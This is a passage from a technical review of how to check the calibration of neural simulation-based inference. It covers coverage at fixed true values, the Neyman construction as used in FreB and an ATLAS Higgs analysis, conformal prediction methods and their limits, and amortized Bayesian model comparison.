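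Efficiency can also be high when the network's posterior is wrong. Suppose the true posterior has two equal peaks and the network's posterior matches one exactly but misses the other. All the draws then have the same weight and the efficiency is 100%, although half the probability is missing. *Rapid Multiparameter Gravitational-Wave Tests of General Relativity with Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026), which reweights draws in 21 dimensions, states that the network's draws must cover the whole posterior. NPE training encourages this, since the loss becomes infinite if the network gives zero density to a true value, but a finite training set can't ensure it for every observation.

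However, a missed peak would make the estimated evidence too low. Missing half the probability lowers the log evidence by 0.69. For two mergers, Dax and colleagues compared their log evidence estimates with those of a conventional sampler and found differences of 0.09 and 0.15, so a loss that large is very unlikely in either case.

For stellar streams, there is no likelihood to use in the weights. A learned likelihood could be used instead, but a high efficiency would then show only that two networks agree.

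## Does coverage hold at each possible true value?

Fermi's constant has a single true value, but expected coverage averages over many values drawn from the prior. An estimator can therefore pass the check even if its regions usually miss the true value. To detect such failures, a tester can measure coverage at a fixed true value θ₀ by running the simulator there many times and counting how often the regions contain θ₀.

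### The exact posterior fails this test too

In the Gaussian example, the exact 95% region is x/2 ± 1.39. If the true value is θ₀, the centre x/2 comes from N(θ₀/2, 1/4), so on average it lies only halfway between zero and the truth. The region contains θ₀ when its centre is within 1.39 of θ₀, which happens with probability

P(θ₀ ∈ C(x) | θ = θ₀) = Φ(θ₀ + 2.77) − Φ(θ₀ − 2.77)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

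| True value θ₀ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the exact 95% region | 99% | 96% | 78% | 41% | 11% |

These rates average exactly 95% over the prior. Coverage is above 95% for true values within about 1.13 of zero, which make up 74% of prior draws, and below 95% for the rest.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the 95% means. A Bayesian reads it as the probability, given x, that θ lies in the region, and this is 95% for every x. The prior puts only 0.3% of its probability beyond ±3, so a Bayesian can accept missing most of those values in exchange for shorter intervals elsewhere. Someone who considers θ = 3 plausible should have chosen a wider prior. With a flat prior, the posterior is N(x, 1), and its interval x ± 1.96 covers every true value 95% of the time.

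A frequentist would object that constants of nature aren't drawn from a prior. If the constant is 3, then θ = 3 in every repetition of the experiment, and 59% of the intervals will exclude it. Coverage averaged over the prior then doesn't describe any actual series of experiments. Dax and colleagues note that frequentist inference uses no prior, so it still works when no reliable one exists.

The disagreement is milder when the parameter varies across a population, as the masses of merging black holes do. The prior can then be the real distribution of masses, and expected coverage is the long-run fraction of intervals that contain the true mass. But that fraction may still be far lower for unusually heavy black holes.

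According to the table, a neural estimator that has learned this posterior exactly would have 78% coverage at θ₀ = 2. A shortfall at a fixed true value is therefore evidence of a network error only if the exact posterior doesn't have the same shortfall.

### A cosmological test at one true value

Alokda, Porciani and Eggemeier (2026), in *Coverage is not enough*, ran this kind of test on f_NL, which measures how far the density fluctuations of the early universe departed from a Gaussian distribution. They had 1,000 simulations of dark matter clustering, with f_NL spread between −300 and 300. They trained contrastive NRE, a variant whose classifier compares several candidate parameter values at once, on 800 of them and used the other 200 for validation. Then they applied the trained networks to 1,000 further simulations that all had f_NL = 0, close to the value that the simplest theories of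 inflation predict.

The networks took summaries of each simulation as input instead of the full map of matter. The power spectrum (7 numbers) measures how strongly matter clusters at each scale. The bispectrum (62 numbers) measures correlations among three waves in the density field, and 41 wavelet coefficients capture further structure. For each set of summaries, Alokda and colleagues chose the training settings that made the SBC ranks most uniform, and the resulting networks passed both SBC and TARP.

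The comparison posteriors come from an explicit likelihood, which assumes the summaries follow a Gaussian distribution around a mean that depends smoothly on f_NL. The table shows how often each method's intervals contained the true value of zero.

| Summaries | Network, 68% level | Gaussian likelihood, 68% level | Network, 95% level | Gaussian likelihood, 95% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power spectrum | 58% | 71% | 93% | 97% |
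| Bispectrum | 60% | 72% | 95% | 99% |
| Power spectrum and bispectrum | 62% | 71% | 96% | 97% |
| Wavelets | 59% | 70% | 91% | 97% |
| All three | 60% | 73% | 91% | 98% |

With 1,000 tests, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points at the 68% level and 0.7 at the 95% level, so chance can't explain the networks' low coverage at the 68% level. In the first three rows, coverage at the 95% level is nearly right. Alokda and colleagues conclude that these posteriors are too concentrated at the centre and too broad in the tails. The posteriors that use wavelets are too narrow at both levels.

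The networks lost information when they combined the power spectrum and bispectrum, yet still passed coverage checks. More data should usually narrow a posterior. With the Gaussian likelihood, the combined posterior was at least as narrow as the narrower of the two separate ones in 84.3% of cases. For the networks, this happened in only 6.7% of cases when Alokda and colleagues chose the settings by SBC, and in 19.8% when they used the ordinary training loss. Even an exact method needn't reach 100%, because information is guaranteed to grow only on average over data sets. The networks' combined intervals were wider than those from the Gaussian likelihood but contained the truth less often, so their centres must have been less accurate as well.

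Most of the discrepancy remained when Alokda and colleagues compared the networks' combined posteriors with the separate posteriors from the Gaussian likelihood. They were testing a harmless explanation, that the networks had extracted more than the Gaussian likelihood could from each summary alone, which would make the networks' separate posteriors hard to narrow further. The number of inputs doesn't explain the discrepancy either, since the networks with all three summaries had more inputs and narrowed the posterior in 48% of cases.

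### How far the comparison can be trusted

The Gaussian likelihood is also an approximation. Alokda and colleagues applied six tests of normality to each set of summaries. Only the power spectrum passed all six, while the bispectrum, alone or combined with the power spectrum, failed five. They therefore treat the Gaussian posterior as a sound reference only for the power spectrum and warn that for the other summaries, some of the disagreement may come from the reference. The Gaussian method also had an advantage because its noise estimate came from simulations at f_NL = 0, the value used in the test, while the networks were trained on simulations spread over the whole range.

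They also warn that even an exact posterior need not have the stated coverage at a fixed true value, so they use these rates only to compare methods. They say the rates would match the stated levels under any one of three conditions: a prior designed for the purpose, a large amount of data, or an approximately Gaussian posterior. The third isn't enough by itself, because the prior must also be nearly flat across the width of the posterior. In the running example, the posterior is exactly Gaussian, but its coverage at θ₀ = 3 is 41%. Their simulations spread f_NL evenly over a wide range and the test value is in the middle of it, so the stated levels are probably a fair standard for their test.

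It is unclear from the study whether the average coverage was right. If it was also only 60% at the 68% level, about 20% of the SBC ranks would fall in the lowest 16% of the range. With 200 validation simulations, that excess is about 1.5 standard errors, which SBC would probably not detect. The networks may therefore have been overconfident across much of the prior, or only near zero with compensating errors elsewhere. Tests at other true values would distinguish these cases, but Alokda and colleagues had repeated simulations only at zero. In a June 2026 talk, also called *Coverage is not enough*, Alokda (2026) granted that coverage is enough in theory, but said that checking every point of the prior might take more simulations than training does.

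### The Neyman construction

A confidence set can also be constructed to have the intended coverage at every true value. *Profile Likelihoods in Cosmology* (2024) explains the classical method, which Jerzy Neyman developed in the 1930s. The method tests every possible parameter value as a hypothesis, and the values it doesn't reject form the set.

The tests use a score λ(x; θ) that is high when θ fits the data x well. A network's posterior density will do. For each θ₀, one simulates many data sets from θ₀ and finds the cut-off c(θ₀) that the score exceeds 95% of the time. The confidence set for an observation x is then

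{ θ : λ(x; θ) ≥ c(θ) }

The true value θ* belongs to this set exactly when λ(x; θ*) ≥ c(θ*). Since the data came from θ*, the choice of c(θ*) ensures that this happens 95% of the time. The argument doesn't require a prior or a score that approximates anything well.

In the Gaussian example, let the score be the exact posterior density. The density falls as θ moves away from x/2, so a cut-off on it sets a maximum distance from x/2. For a credible region, this distance is always 1.39. For the Neyman construction, it is 0.98 at θ₀ = 0, 1.82 at θ₀ = 2 and 2.32 at θ₀ = 3, because the prior shifts x/2 towards 0.

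| Observation x | Exact 95% credible region | 95% confidence set | Posterior probability of the confidence set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.39 to 1.39 | −1.64 to 1.64 | 98% |
| 2 | −0.39 to 2.39 | 0.02 to 3.64 | 92% |
| 4 | 0.61 to 3.39 | 0.78 to 5.64 | 96% |

The confidence set contains the true value 95% of the time, whatever that value is. But as the last column shows, someone who believes the prior and sees x = 2 should assign only 92% probability to the set containing it.

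An overconfident score still gives valid confidence sets after calibration. The toy estimator with half the correct standard deviation has 67% expected coverage, but its density decreases with distance from x/2, as the true posterior's does, so after calibration it gives exactly the same confidence sets as the true posterior. An estimator that returns the prior also becomes valid, but it is useless. Its score for a given θ is the same whatever the data, so the score never falls below the cut-off for that θ, and the confidence set contains every parameter value.

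### Learning the cut-offs

Done directly, the construction needs a batch of simulations at each parameter value. With 1,000 simulations at each of 100 values, one parameter takes 100,000 simulations, and a grid over three parameters takes a billion. *Likelihood-Free Frequentist Inference* avoids the batches by learning the cut-off as a function of θ:

1. Draw parameter values θᵢ from across the whole range of interest, and simulate one data set xᵢ from each.
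2. Compute the score of each true value, λ(xᵢ; θᵢ).
3. Train a quantile regression on these scores. For each θ, it predicts the value that the score falls below 5% of the time, and this is the cut-off c(θ).
4. For a real observation, keep every θ whose score is at least c(θ).

The tester then checks the result on a separate set of simulations, recording whether each θᵢ lies in the confidence set for its own xᵢ and training a classifier to predict this from θ. The classifier's output estimates the coverage at each true value. The local coverage test of Zhao and colleagues is similar but predicts from the data instead of θ.

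Carzon, Masserano and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy scientific inference for inverse problems with generative models*, apply this approach to neural posteriors in a protocol called FreB, short for Frequentist-Bayes. The score is the network's posterior density. FreB can also turn the score into a p-value,

h(x; θ) = P( λ(X; θ) ≤ λ(x; θ) | θ )

where X is a new data set simulated from θ. The set of all θ with h > α is then a confidence set at level 1 − α, for every α at once. Carzon and colleagues prove that no other increasing transformation of the score achieves this.

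In one demonstration, they used the running example. They trained a normalizing flow on 100,000 simulations with the N(0, 1) prior, then calibrated it on 50,000 simulations with θ spread evenly from −10 to 10. At θ = 4, the exact posterior's 90% interval contains the true value only 5% of the time. After calibration, coverage was close to 90% across the range.

### Gamma rays from unfamiliar sources

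A more realistic case concerns high-energy gamma rays. The atmosphere stops them, so astronomers observe the shower of secondary particles that reaches the ground and infer the original ray's energy and direction. Carzon and colleagues trained a flow-matching network on about 1.07 million simulated showers, weighted to have the energies of rays from the Crab Nebula. They then built 90% highest-density regions for showers from three simulated sources:

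| Source | Average coverage of the 90% regions |
|---|---|
| Crab Nebula | 86% |
| Markarian 421, a bright active galaxy | 81% |
| Hypothetical dark matter annihilation | 73% |

Dark matter would produce more very-high-energy rays, which are rare in the Crab data, and the network's estimates for these rays were too low. The prior again pulled estimates toward more common energies, and this bias would do the most harm in a search for something new. Coverage was also slightly low for the Crab itself, so the prior's energy distribution probably isn't the only source of error.

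Calibrating the same network's posteriors on another 98,765 showers brought coverage to about 90% for all three sources. Coverage was roughly uniform across energies and angles in a check on 42,270 further showers. The test used an idealised detector that records every particle reaching the ground, so the percentages don't describe a real observatory.

FreB can also reconcile analyses that start from different priors. In another case study, Carzon and colleagues inferred five properties of a simulated star under two models of the Milky Way. The two posteriors disagreed sharply. For this star, the 90% credible regions from both models had 0% coverage, while FreB's confidence sets had coverage close to 90% under both.

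All of this requires calibration data from the same physical process as the real data. The parameter values can follow a different distribution, but the likelihood must be the same.

### Higgs bosons at the Large Hadron Collider

Particle physicists have used the Neyman construction with neural networks on real data. In *Measurement of off-shell Higgs boson production*, the ATLAS Collaboration (2024) looked for Higgs bosons that have far more than the usual mass and decay into four electrons or muons. The parameter μ is the strength of this signal, 1 in the Standard Model and 0 if the process doesn't occur. The signal interferes with background processes, so the data change with μ in a complicated way, and a histogram of any single quantity loses information.

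ATLAS trained classifiers to distinguish each physical process from a fixed reference, and converted their outputs into density ratios as in NRE. How much each process contributes at a given μ is known from physics, so these ratios can be combined into a likelihood ratio for every μ. Each ratio is averaged over 100 to 700 networks. The score compares the best fit at a given μ with the best fit overall, after adjusting 127 nuisance parameters that represent uncertainties in the detector and the theory.

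ATLAS found the cut-offs by simulating repetitions of the experiment. The large-sample theory that supplies cut-offs for many measurements doesn't apply here, because the interference can produce two separate best fits and μ can't be negative. The collaboration's methods paper, *An implementation of neural simulation-based inference for parameter estimation in ATLAS* (2024), used 15,000 repetitions for each distribution of the score in a simplified version of the analysis.

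The new analysis rejected μ = 0 at 2.5 standard deviations, compared with 0.8 for a histogram analysis of the same data. Part of this difference was luck. The expected significance, a fairer measure of the method, rose from 0.5 to 1.3.

The physicists checked the networks in several ways before relying on them:

- They compared the predicted density ratios with ratios counted directly from simulated events, at μ = 0.3 and μ = 1.7.
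- They used the ratios to reweight events simulated at μ = 1, and checked that the result matched events at the other two values.
- They trained a second network to tell reweighted events from directly simulated ones, and it couldn't.
- They fitted simulated data with known μ over a wide range and recovered the right value, even after replacing the simulation of the main background with one from a different program.

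These checks matter more than the Neyman argument might suggest. In a histogram analysis, a poor classifier only makes the measurement less sensitive, because physicists can calculate the probability of each bin's count exactly. ATLAS researchers warn that in the neural analysis, errors in the ratios can bias the result. The calibration doesn't fully protect against this, because ATLAS made its simulated repetitions by reweighting one large sample with learned density ratios. If those ratios are wrong, the cut-offs can be wrong. The cut-offs are independent of the networks' quality only when the calibration data come straight from the simulator.

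### What the guarantee costs

Confidence sets are usually larger than credible regions. In the Gaussian example, the 95% credible region has length 2.77, while the confidence sets based on the posterior density have an average length of about 3.4. The standard interval x ± 1.96, which ignores the prior, has length 3.92. Carzon and colleagues prove that using the exact posterior density as the score gives the smallest average size among all valid sets, when the average is taken over data from the same prior. A poor network or an unsuitable prior therefore makes the sets larger without making them invalid.

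Calibration is harder with many parameters, because the cut-off has to be right everywhere in the parameter space. Carzon and colleagues used 500,000 calibration examples for the five stellar properties, and coverage was generally closer to 90% than before but not exactly 90%. ATLAS had 127 nuisance parameters and couldn't calibrate every combination. The repetitions used the best-fitting nuisance values at each μ, so the guarantee doesn't extend to all possible values. The networks also couldn't learn the parameters' joint effects, because ATLAS typically has simulations at only three settings of each parameter, varied one at a time. The analysis therefore treats the effects as independent and interpolates between the settings. Even the simplified version, with two sources of uncertainty, took about 4,000 GPU-hours to train.

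Learned cut-offs also make an exact guarantee approximate. Carzon and colleagues prove that coverage approaches the stated level as the number of calibration simulations grows, and Cabezas and colleagues have a similar result for their method of learning cut-offs. *Amortized Simulation-Based Frequentist Inference for Tractable and Intractable Likelihoods* (2023) similarly states that its sets are valid to the degree that the learned distribution of the score is accurate. Even small errors affect coverage. At θ₀ = 3 in the Gaussian example, a maximum distance that is 10% too short lowers coverage from 95% to 88%.

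The classifier that checks coverage across the parameter space is also a learned model, and it can smooth over a narrow region where coverage drops. A tester can check a particular value θ₀ without a learned model by simulating data sets from it and measuring coverage directly. With 1,000 data sets, an estimate of 95% coverage has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points.

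## What does conformal prediction guarantee around a learned posterior?

If an estimator's 95% regions contain the true value too rarely, the user can take larger regions and label those 95% instead. For the toy estimator, these would be the 99.99% regions, which have 95% coverage. Conformal prediction makes this kind of correction with a proven guarantee. If the simulator and prior are right, the corrected regions contain the true value at least 95% of the time on average, whatever the estimator.

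### Recalibration without a guarantee

Relabelling becomes impractical when an estimator's posteriors are much too narrow. If the estimator's standard deviation is a third of the correct one, a 95% region must extend 5.9 of the estimator's standard deviations from the centre, and only about four posterior draws in a billion fall outside that region. Cai and colleagues instead stretch the posterior samples around their mean. For each simulated case, they calculate how many of the estimator's standard deviations separate the true value from the posterior mean. The standard deviation of these numbers over all cases is the stretch factor. When they made the exact posteriors of the Gaussian example three times too narrow, the method gave a factor of 3.08, and the stretched 95% intervals had 95.1% coverage.

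In a harder second test, they applied a fast approximation called ADVI to the eight-schools model and checked its posteriors for the average effect of the training course. The stretch factor was 2.48, although accurate posteriors were only about twice as wide as ADVI's. ADVI's posteriors were also off-centre, by amounts that varied between data sets. The extra width made up for this on average, so posteriors that were nearly centred became too wide.

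Cai and colleagues point out that their method assumes a correct model, adjusts one quantity at a time and leaves the joint distribution of several parameters uncorrected. Coverage is right only on average over the prior, so any single adjusted posterior may be wrong. They also show that the method harms even an exact posterior if one tries to focus the correction by drawing the test parameters from the posterior for the observed data instead of from the prior, with no other change. At x = 2 in the Gaussian example, this would replace the correct N(1, 1/2) with N(1.5, 3/8), which is shifted and too narrow.

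### Split conformal prediction

The method needs a nonconformity score s(θ, x), a number that is large when θ seems a poor match for x. One choice is 1/q(θ | x), the inverse of the estimator's density. The steps are:

1. Train the estimator and fix the score.
2. Simulate n fresh calibration cases (θᵢ, xᵢ) from the prior and simulator, and compute sᵢ = s(θᵢ, xᵢ) for each.
3. Let k be (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number. The cut-off ŝ is the k-th smallest calibration score.
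4. For a new observation x, report the set C(x) = { θ : s(θ, x) ≤ ŝ }.

If k is larger than n, the cut-off is infinite and the set contains every parameter value. At the 95% level this happens with fewer than 19 calibration cases.

To prove the guarantee, suppose the new observation x and its true value θ* come from the same prior and simulator as the calibration cases. The score doesn't depend on any of these cases, so the n calibration scores and s(θ*, x) are exchangeable, meaning that all orderings of the n + 1 numbers are equally likely. Without ties, θ* lies in C(x) exactly when its score is among the k smallest of the n + 1. Therefore

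P(θ* ∈ C(x)) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

Ties can only raise this probability. The argument requires neither an accurate estimator nor a large n, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) emphasise in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*.

SBC also relies on uniform ranks, but it ranks the true value among the estimator's draws for the same data, so errors in the estimator can make the ranks non-uniform. Conformal prediction ranks one case's score among the scores of other cases, which gives uniform ranks for any estimator. It can therefore guarantee coverage even when the posterior is inaccurate, so the guarantee is no evidence of the posterior's accuracy.

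With 199 calibration cases and a 95% target, k is 200 × 0.95 = 190, so the cut-off is the 190th smallest score. Coverage is then exactly 95% on average over repetitions of the whole procedure, including the calibration simulations. A user calibrates only once, however, and the resulting cut-off may be a little high or low. If the score is continuous, the coverage of a particular cut-off behaves like the 190th smallest of 199 uniform random numbers. This has a Beta(190, 10) distribution, with mean 95% and standard deviation

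√(0.95 × 0.05 / 201) ≈ 1.5 percentage points

About one calibration in ten gives a cut-off with coverage below 93%, and every later analysis that uses that cut-off has the same low coverage. With 1,999 calibration cases, the standard deviation of coverage across calibrations falls to 0.5 percentage points.

### Good and bad estimators under the same guarantee

The table shows results for four estimators in the Gaussian example, using the inverse-density score and unlimited calibration cases. All four have 95% expected coverage after calibration.

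| Estimator | Conformal 95% set | Length | Coverage at x = 0 | Coverage at x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | x/2 ± 1.39 | 2.77 | 95% | 95% |
| Half the correct standard deviation | x/2 ± 1.39 | 2.77 | 95% | 95% |
| Prior | 0 ± 1.96 | 3.92 | 99% | 48% |
| Wrong sign, N(−x/2, 1/2) | −x/2 ± 3.10 | 6.20 | Over 99.9% | 10% |

Conformal prediction repairs the second estimator completely, because that estimator orders the parameter values correctly and only its width is wrong. Conformal prediction leaves the prior's interval unchanged. The wrong-sign estimator gets the same guarantee, but its sets are more than twice as long as necessary and usually miss the true value when x is large.

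Set size shows how much an estimator has learned, which coverage alone doesn't. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, prove that conformal prediction with the inverse of the true density as its score, here 1/p(θ | x), and random tie-breaking gives the smallest sets on average among all methods that guarantee coverage for every exchangeable distribution. The better the estimator approximates the posterior, the closer a user can get to that minimum.

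However, the sets with the smallest average size don't have equal coverage for every observation. Suppose half of all observations have an exact posterior with standard deviation 1 and the other half have one with standard deviation 3. A single density cut-off gives about 98% coverage for the first group and 92% for the second. The average length is 7.6, compared with 7.8 for separate 95% regions, because the method covers less often when the posterior is wide and extra coverage requires more length.

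### Choosing between estimators by set size

*Variational Inference with Coverage Guarantees in Simulation-Based Inference* (Patel, McNamara and colleagues, 2024) uses the inverse-density score in a procedure called CANVI. The procedure calibrates several trained estimators, estimates the average size of each one's sets on new simulated data, and picks the estimator with the smallest average. It then computes a new cut-off for that estimator from a second calibration set. Without this last step the guarantee would fail, because the selection favours estimators whose first cut-off was low by luck.

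Patel and colleagues compared three training objectives on a two-parameter time series with changing volatility and an 11-parameter simulator of galaxy spectra. Two of the objectives, ELBO and IWBO, tend to make an estimator concentrate on part of the posterior. The third, FAVI, is the NPE loss. The table gives the coverage of the 95% regions before and after calibration, and the average size of the calibrated sets.

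| Objective | Time series: before, after | Size | Galaxy spectra: before, after | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELBO | 4%, 95% | 1.32 | 68%, 95% | Infinite |
| IWBO | 41%, 95% | 1.42 | 92%, 95% | 1.4 × 10⁹ |
| NPE loss | 93%, 95% | 0.75 | 95%, 95% | 5.4 × 10⁶ |

The size is infinite because the ELBO estimator was so narrow that its density at the cut-off rounded to zero. In the galaxy example, Patel and colleagues consider both the ELBO and IWBO sets too large to be informative. But volumes in 11 dimensions can exaggerate the difference. The IWBO sets have about 260 times the volume of the NPE sets, which amounts to a factor of about 1.7 in width for each parameter. Volume also depends on how each parameter is expressed, so the estimator with the smallest sets for a mass may not have the smallest sets for its logarithm.

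On standard SBI benchmarks, 10% of the simulation budget was reserved for calibrating an NPE network, and coverage was measured on 1,000 new cases. The calibrated coverage curves lay along the diagonal, while those of ordinary and balanced estimators did not reliably do so. Calibration took less than a second per task. The main drawback is that the network can't train on the reserved simulations.

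Patel and colleagues state that if the estimator is exact, their sets are its highest-density regions and have correct coverage at every observation. This is true in the Gaussian example, where every posterior has the same width, but the example with two widths shows that it is not true in general.

### Adapting the sets to the observation

Cabezas and colleagues developed CP4SBI to bring coverage closer to the stated level at each observation. It has two variants.

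The first variant, called CDF, replaces the score with its rank within the posterior for the same x. It draws samples from q(θ | x) and computes the fraction whose score is no higher than that of θ. With an inverse-density score, the highest-density coverage test records this same fraction, so a cut-off of 0.99 gives the estimator's own 99% region. CDF is thus the relabelling method with a conformal guarantee added. In the two-width example, CDF gives both groups 95% coverage when the posterior is exact.

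It has the same weakness as relabelling. If an estimator's posteriors are three times too narrow, about a quarter of true values lie outside all of 1,000 posterior draws. The cut-off is then 1, so the set contains the whole parameter space.

The second variant, LoCart, trains a regression tree to predict the score from the data. The tree divides the possible observations into groups with similar scores, and each group gets its own conformal cut-off. Coverage is at least 95% within every group as well as overall. The proof requires one set of simulations to build the tree and another to set the cut-offs, but Cabezas and colleagues used the same simulations for both and report that this had little effect on average coverage.

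LoCart can correct the size of a set but not the order in which the estimator ranks parameter values. If the estimator returns the prior, a group of observations near x = 4 would get an interval of about ±3.16, which has the right coverage there but is more than twice as long as the exact region.

Cabezas and colleagues tested both variants at the 90% level on ten benchmarks with known posteriors. They trained on 8,000 simulations, calibrated on 2,000, and measured the average gap between 90% and the coverage at a fixed observation. With NPE, their variants did better on eight benchmarks than the estimator's own regions, a single conformal cut-off and another recalibration method. The single cut-off did best on Lotka–Volterra. With a diffusion model, LoCart was among the best methods on seven benchmarks. Some benchmarks had posterior samples to compare with for only ten observations, so those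 results are weak evidence about rare data.

With a total budget of 2,000 simulations, LoCart did about as well as the single cut-off, probably because each group had too few calibration cases. The CDF variant did better at that budget, but its coverage at each observation approaches the target only if the estimator approaches the true posterior. Under regularity conditions, LoCart's coverage at each observation approaches the target as the number of calibration cases grows.

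### Why no method can guarantee coverage at every observation

These guarantees apply in the limit of unlimited simulations, and a theorem explains why they can't be much stronger. Vladimir Vovk proved a version of it in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman proved another in 2014. Suppose a method uses a finite number of cases and guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α at every observation, for every possible joint distribution of parameters and data. If no single observation has positive probability and the parameter space is unbounded, then the method's sets have infinite expected size at almost every observation.

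Tibshirani and colleagues give a short proof that compares two scenarios. They fix an arbitrary observation x₀ and first assume that the parameter space has a finite volume V.

1. In the first world, the simulator is the real one.
2. The second world is identical except at x₀, where the true parameter is equally likely to be anywhere in the parameter space.
3. The calibration data almost never include x₀ exactly, so they have the same distribution in both worlds. The method therefore has the same distribution of sets at x₀ in both.
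4. In the second world, the probability that the set contains the true value is its expected volume divided by V. The guarantee requires this to be at least 1 − α.
5. The expected volume at x₀ is therefore at least (1 − α)V in the first world too.

If the parameter space is unbounded, the argument applies to larger and larger finite pieces, so the expected size is infinite. A method does just as well if it ignores the data and returns the whole space with probability 95% and the empty set otherwise.

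Knowing the prior doesn't help, since changing the posterior at one point with zero probability leaves the prior unchanged. The theorem rules out a guarantee that makes no assumptions about how the posterior varies with the data. Real posteriors usually vary smoothly, and then nearby simulations do carry information about the posterior at x₀, but a user who relies on this smoothness needs to justify assuming it.

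### Weaker guarantees that survive

In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020) consider a weaker requirement of 95% coverage within every group of observations that makes up at least a fraction δ of the total. If δ is 10%, ordinary conformal sets at the 99.5% level meet this requirement, because even if all the misses fall in one group, its miss rate is at most 0.5%/10% = 5%. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better than raising the conformal level in this way, so the sets must be very wide when δ is small.

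Useful guarantees are possible for a limited collection of groups:

- **Groups fixed in advance.** The user divides the observations into a few groups and calibrates each separately, as LoCart does within its tree. Each group needs enough calibration cases.
- **Simple shapes.** Coverage can hold within every sufficiently probable ball of similar observations if there are enough simulations for the number of dimensions. For data consisting of d numbers, a version of the guarantee for exchangeable data is no better than the easy solution when there are fewer than about d/2 simulations. With two detector recordings of 8,192 points each, that is about 8,200. Defining the balls by a few summary statistics instead would require far fewer.
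- **Limits on how uneven the coverage is.** Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, average the miss rate over the neighbourhood of each observation and control the root mean square of these local rates. If it is at most 5%, local miss rates can exceed 20% for no more than a sixteenth of observations. An ordinary 5% limit on the average would allow this for up to a quarter.

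Lee and Ren's guarantee is exact for any number of calibration cases. They tested it on simulated data and an abalone data set, but not on a scientific simulator. None of these guarantees applies to one particular observation, such as a specific stellar stream.

### From sets to predictions

A conformal set also provides less information than a posterior because it doesn't give the relative probabilities of the values inside it. A scientist therefore can't use it to calculate the probability that a mass exceeds some threshold or to update on the next observation. Calibrating at many levels produces a family of nested sets but doesn't correct their shape. For the wrong-sign estimator, every set would be centred in the wrong place despite having the right average coverage.

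Some users care less about the parameters than about what the simulator predicts. For them, Byun, Yoon and Chang (2026), in *Prediction Uncertainty Controlled Computer Model Calibration*, calibrate bands around a predicted time series. They draw parameter values from a flow-matching posterior, arrange them in nested sets, and run the simulator on each value to get a band. For each set size, they compute R, the average fraction of time points that the bands miss over n synthetic calibration cases. They choose the smallest size for which

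(nR + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ 10%

The added 1 allows for the worst possible result on the new case. If the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, its expected miss rate is at most 10%.

Byun and colleagues applied conformal calibration to a 2010 measles outbreak in Malawi, counting only weeks with at least 300 reported cases. Without calibration, bands based on the 90% of posterior draws with the highest density missed none of these weeks, but were 6,079 cases wide on average. Bands from a conventional Bayesian analysis missed 3.45% of the weeks and were 3,527 cases wide on average. The calibrated bands were narrower and missed close to 10%. The weeks these bands missed were concentrated in the epidemic's decline, which Byun and colleagues attribute to a flaw in the disease model.

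The guarantee for this outbreak assumes that the real outbreak is exchangeable with the calibration cases. This is a strong assumption, and nobody knows whether it is true, because those cases use parameter values from the network's own posterior for the outbreak, plus invented errors meant to resemble the gap between simulator and reality. Every method here has the same problem. If real data differ systematically from the simulations, the real score no longer has a uniform rank among the calibration scores, and coverage can be far below 95% however many calibration cases there are.

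## How is the calibration of probabilities over competing theories checked?

The checks described so far concern the parameters of a single simulator, but scientists also have to choose between simulators. For example, an astronomer may want to know whether a stellar stream moved through cold or warm dark matter, and have a separate simulator for each. The estimator must then give a probability to each theory on a finite list, M₁ to M_J. A 95% region means little when the list has two or three entries, so testers check the probabilities themselves. If they are calibrated, a theory should be the true source of about 70% of the data sets for which the estimator gives it a probability of 70%.

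### Marginal likelihoods and Bayes factors

Each theory has its own simulator and its own prior over parameters. Its marginal likelihood is the probability of the data averaged over that prior:

p(x | M_j) = ∫ p(x | θ, M_j) p(θ | M_j) dθ

This is the evidence from Bayes' rule, computed for one theory at a time. The Bayes factor K is the ratio of two marginal likelihoods, p(x | M₁)/p(x | M₂). Multiplying it by the prior odds of the two theories gives their posterior odds. For a whole list, the posterior model probability is

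p(M_j | x) = p(x | M_j) p(M_j) / Σ_k p(x | M_k) p(M_k)

In a variant of the Gaussian example, M₁ fixes θ at 0, so x comes from N(0, 1). M₂ gives θ its usual N(0, 1) prior, so x comes from N(0, 2). Observing x = 0 favours M₁ by a factor of 1.41, and observing x = 2 favours M₂ by a factor of 1.92. Values near zero favour M₁ because M₂ spreads its probability over a wider range of data. This built-in preference for simpler theories is a form of Occam's razor.

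It also makes the result depend heavily on the parameter priors. If θ has a prior variance of 100 under M₂ instead of 1, the same x = 2 favours M₁ by a factor of 1.39. Widening the prior further would hardly change the posterior for θ, but it would keep lowering the marginal likelihood of M₂.

### Training a classifier on theories

The integral is usually impossible to compute for a real simulator. Radev, D’Alessandro and colleagues (2020), in *Amortized Bayesian Model Comparison with Evidential Deep Learning*, avoid it by training a classifier:

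1. Draw a theory from the prior over theories.
2. Draw parameters from that theory's prior, and run its simulator to get x.
3. Give the network only x, and train it to predict the theory with the log loss, −log q(M | x).

As in NPE, a flexible network trained on unlimited simulations learns the exact posterior, but over theories instead of parameters. The network does not take the parameters as input, because drawing new ones for each simulation already averages over them. Radev and colleagues call the method amortized Bayesian model comparison.

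*A Deep Learning Method for Comparing Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (Elsemüller, Schnuerch and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to nested data, such as many trials from each of many participants. The network's output does not depend on the order of the participants or of the trials within each participant.

The log loss has a weakness when the evidence is strong. It hardly distinguishes a probability of 0.9999 from 0.999999, although the odds differ a hundredfold. Jeffrey and Wandelt (2023), in *Evidence Networks*, therefore train a network f(x) with a loss of exp(−f/2) when M₁ produced the data and exp(f/2) when M₂ did. If the theories are equally common in training, the average loss is lowest where

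p(x | M₁) exp(−f/2) = p(x | M₂) exp(f/2)

Solving for f gives log K, so the network outputs the log Bayes factor directly. A test on time series of 100 points compared two theories that have about 100 parameters each and differ only in whether there is a steady trend. The exact Bayes factors are known in this case. After training on a million simulations, the average of four networks had a typical error of about 0.02 in log K. In a version with 20 data points, learning each theory's p(x | M) with a normalizing flow and dividing one by the other gave errors more than ten times larger.

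### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

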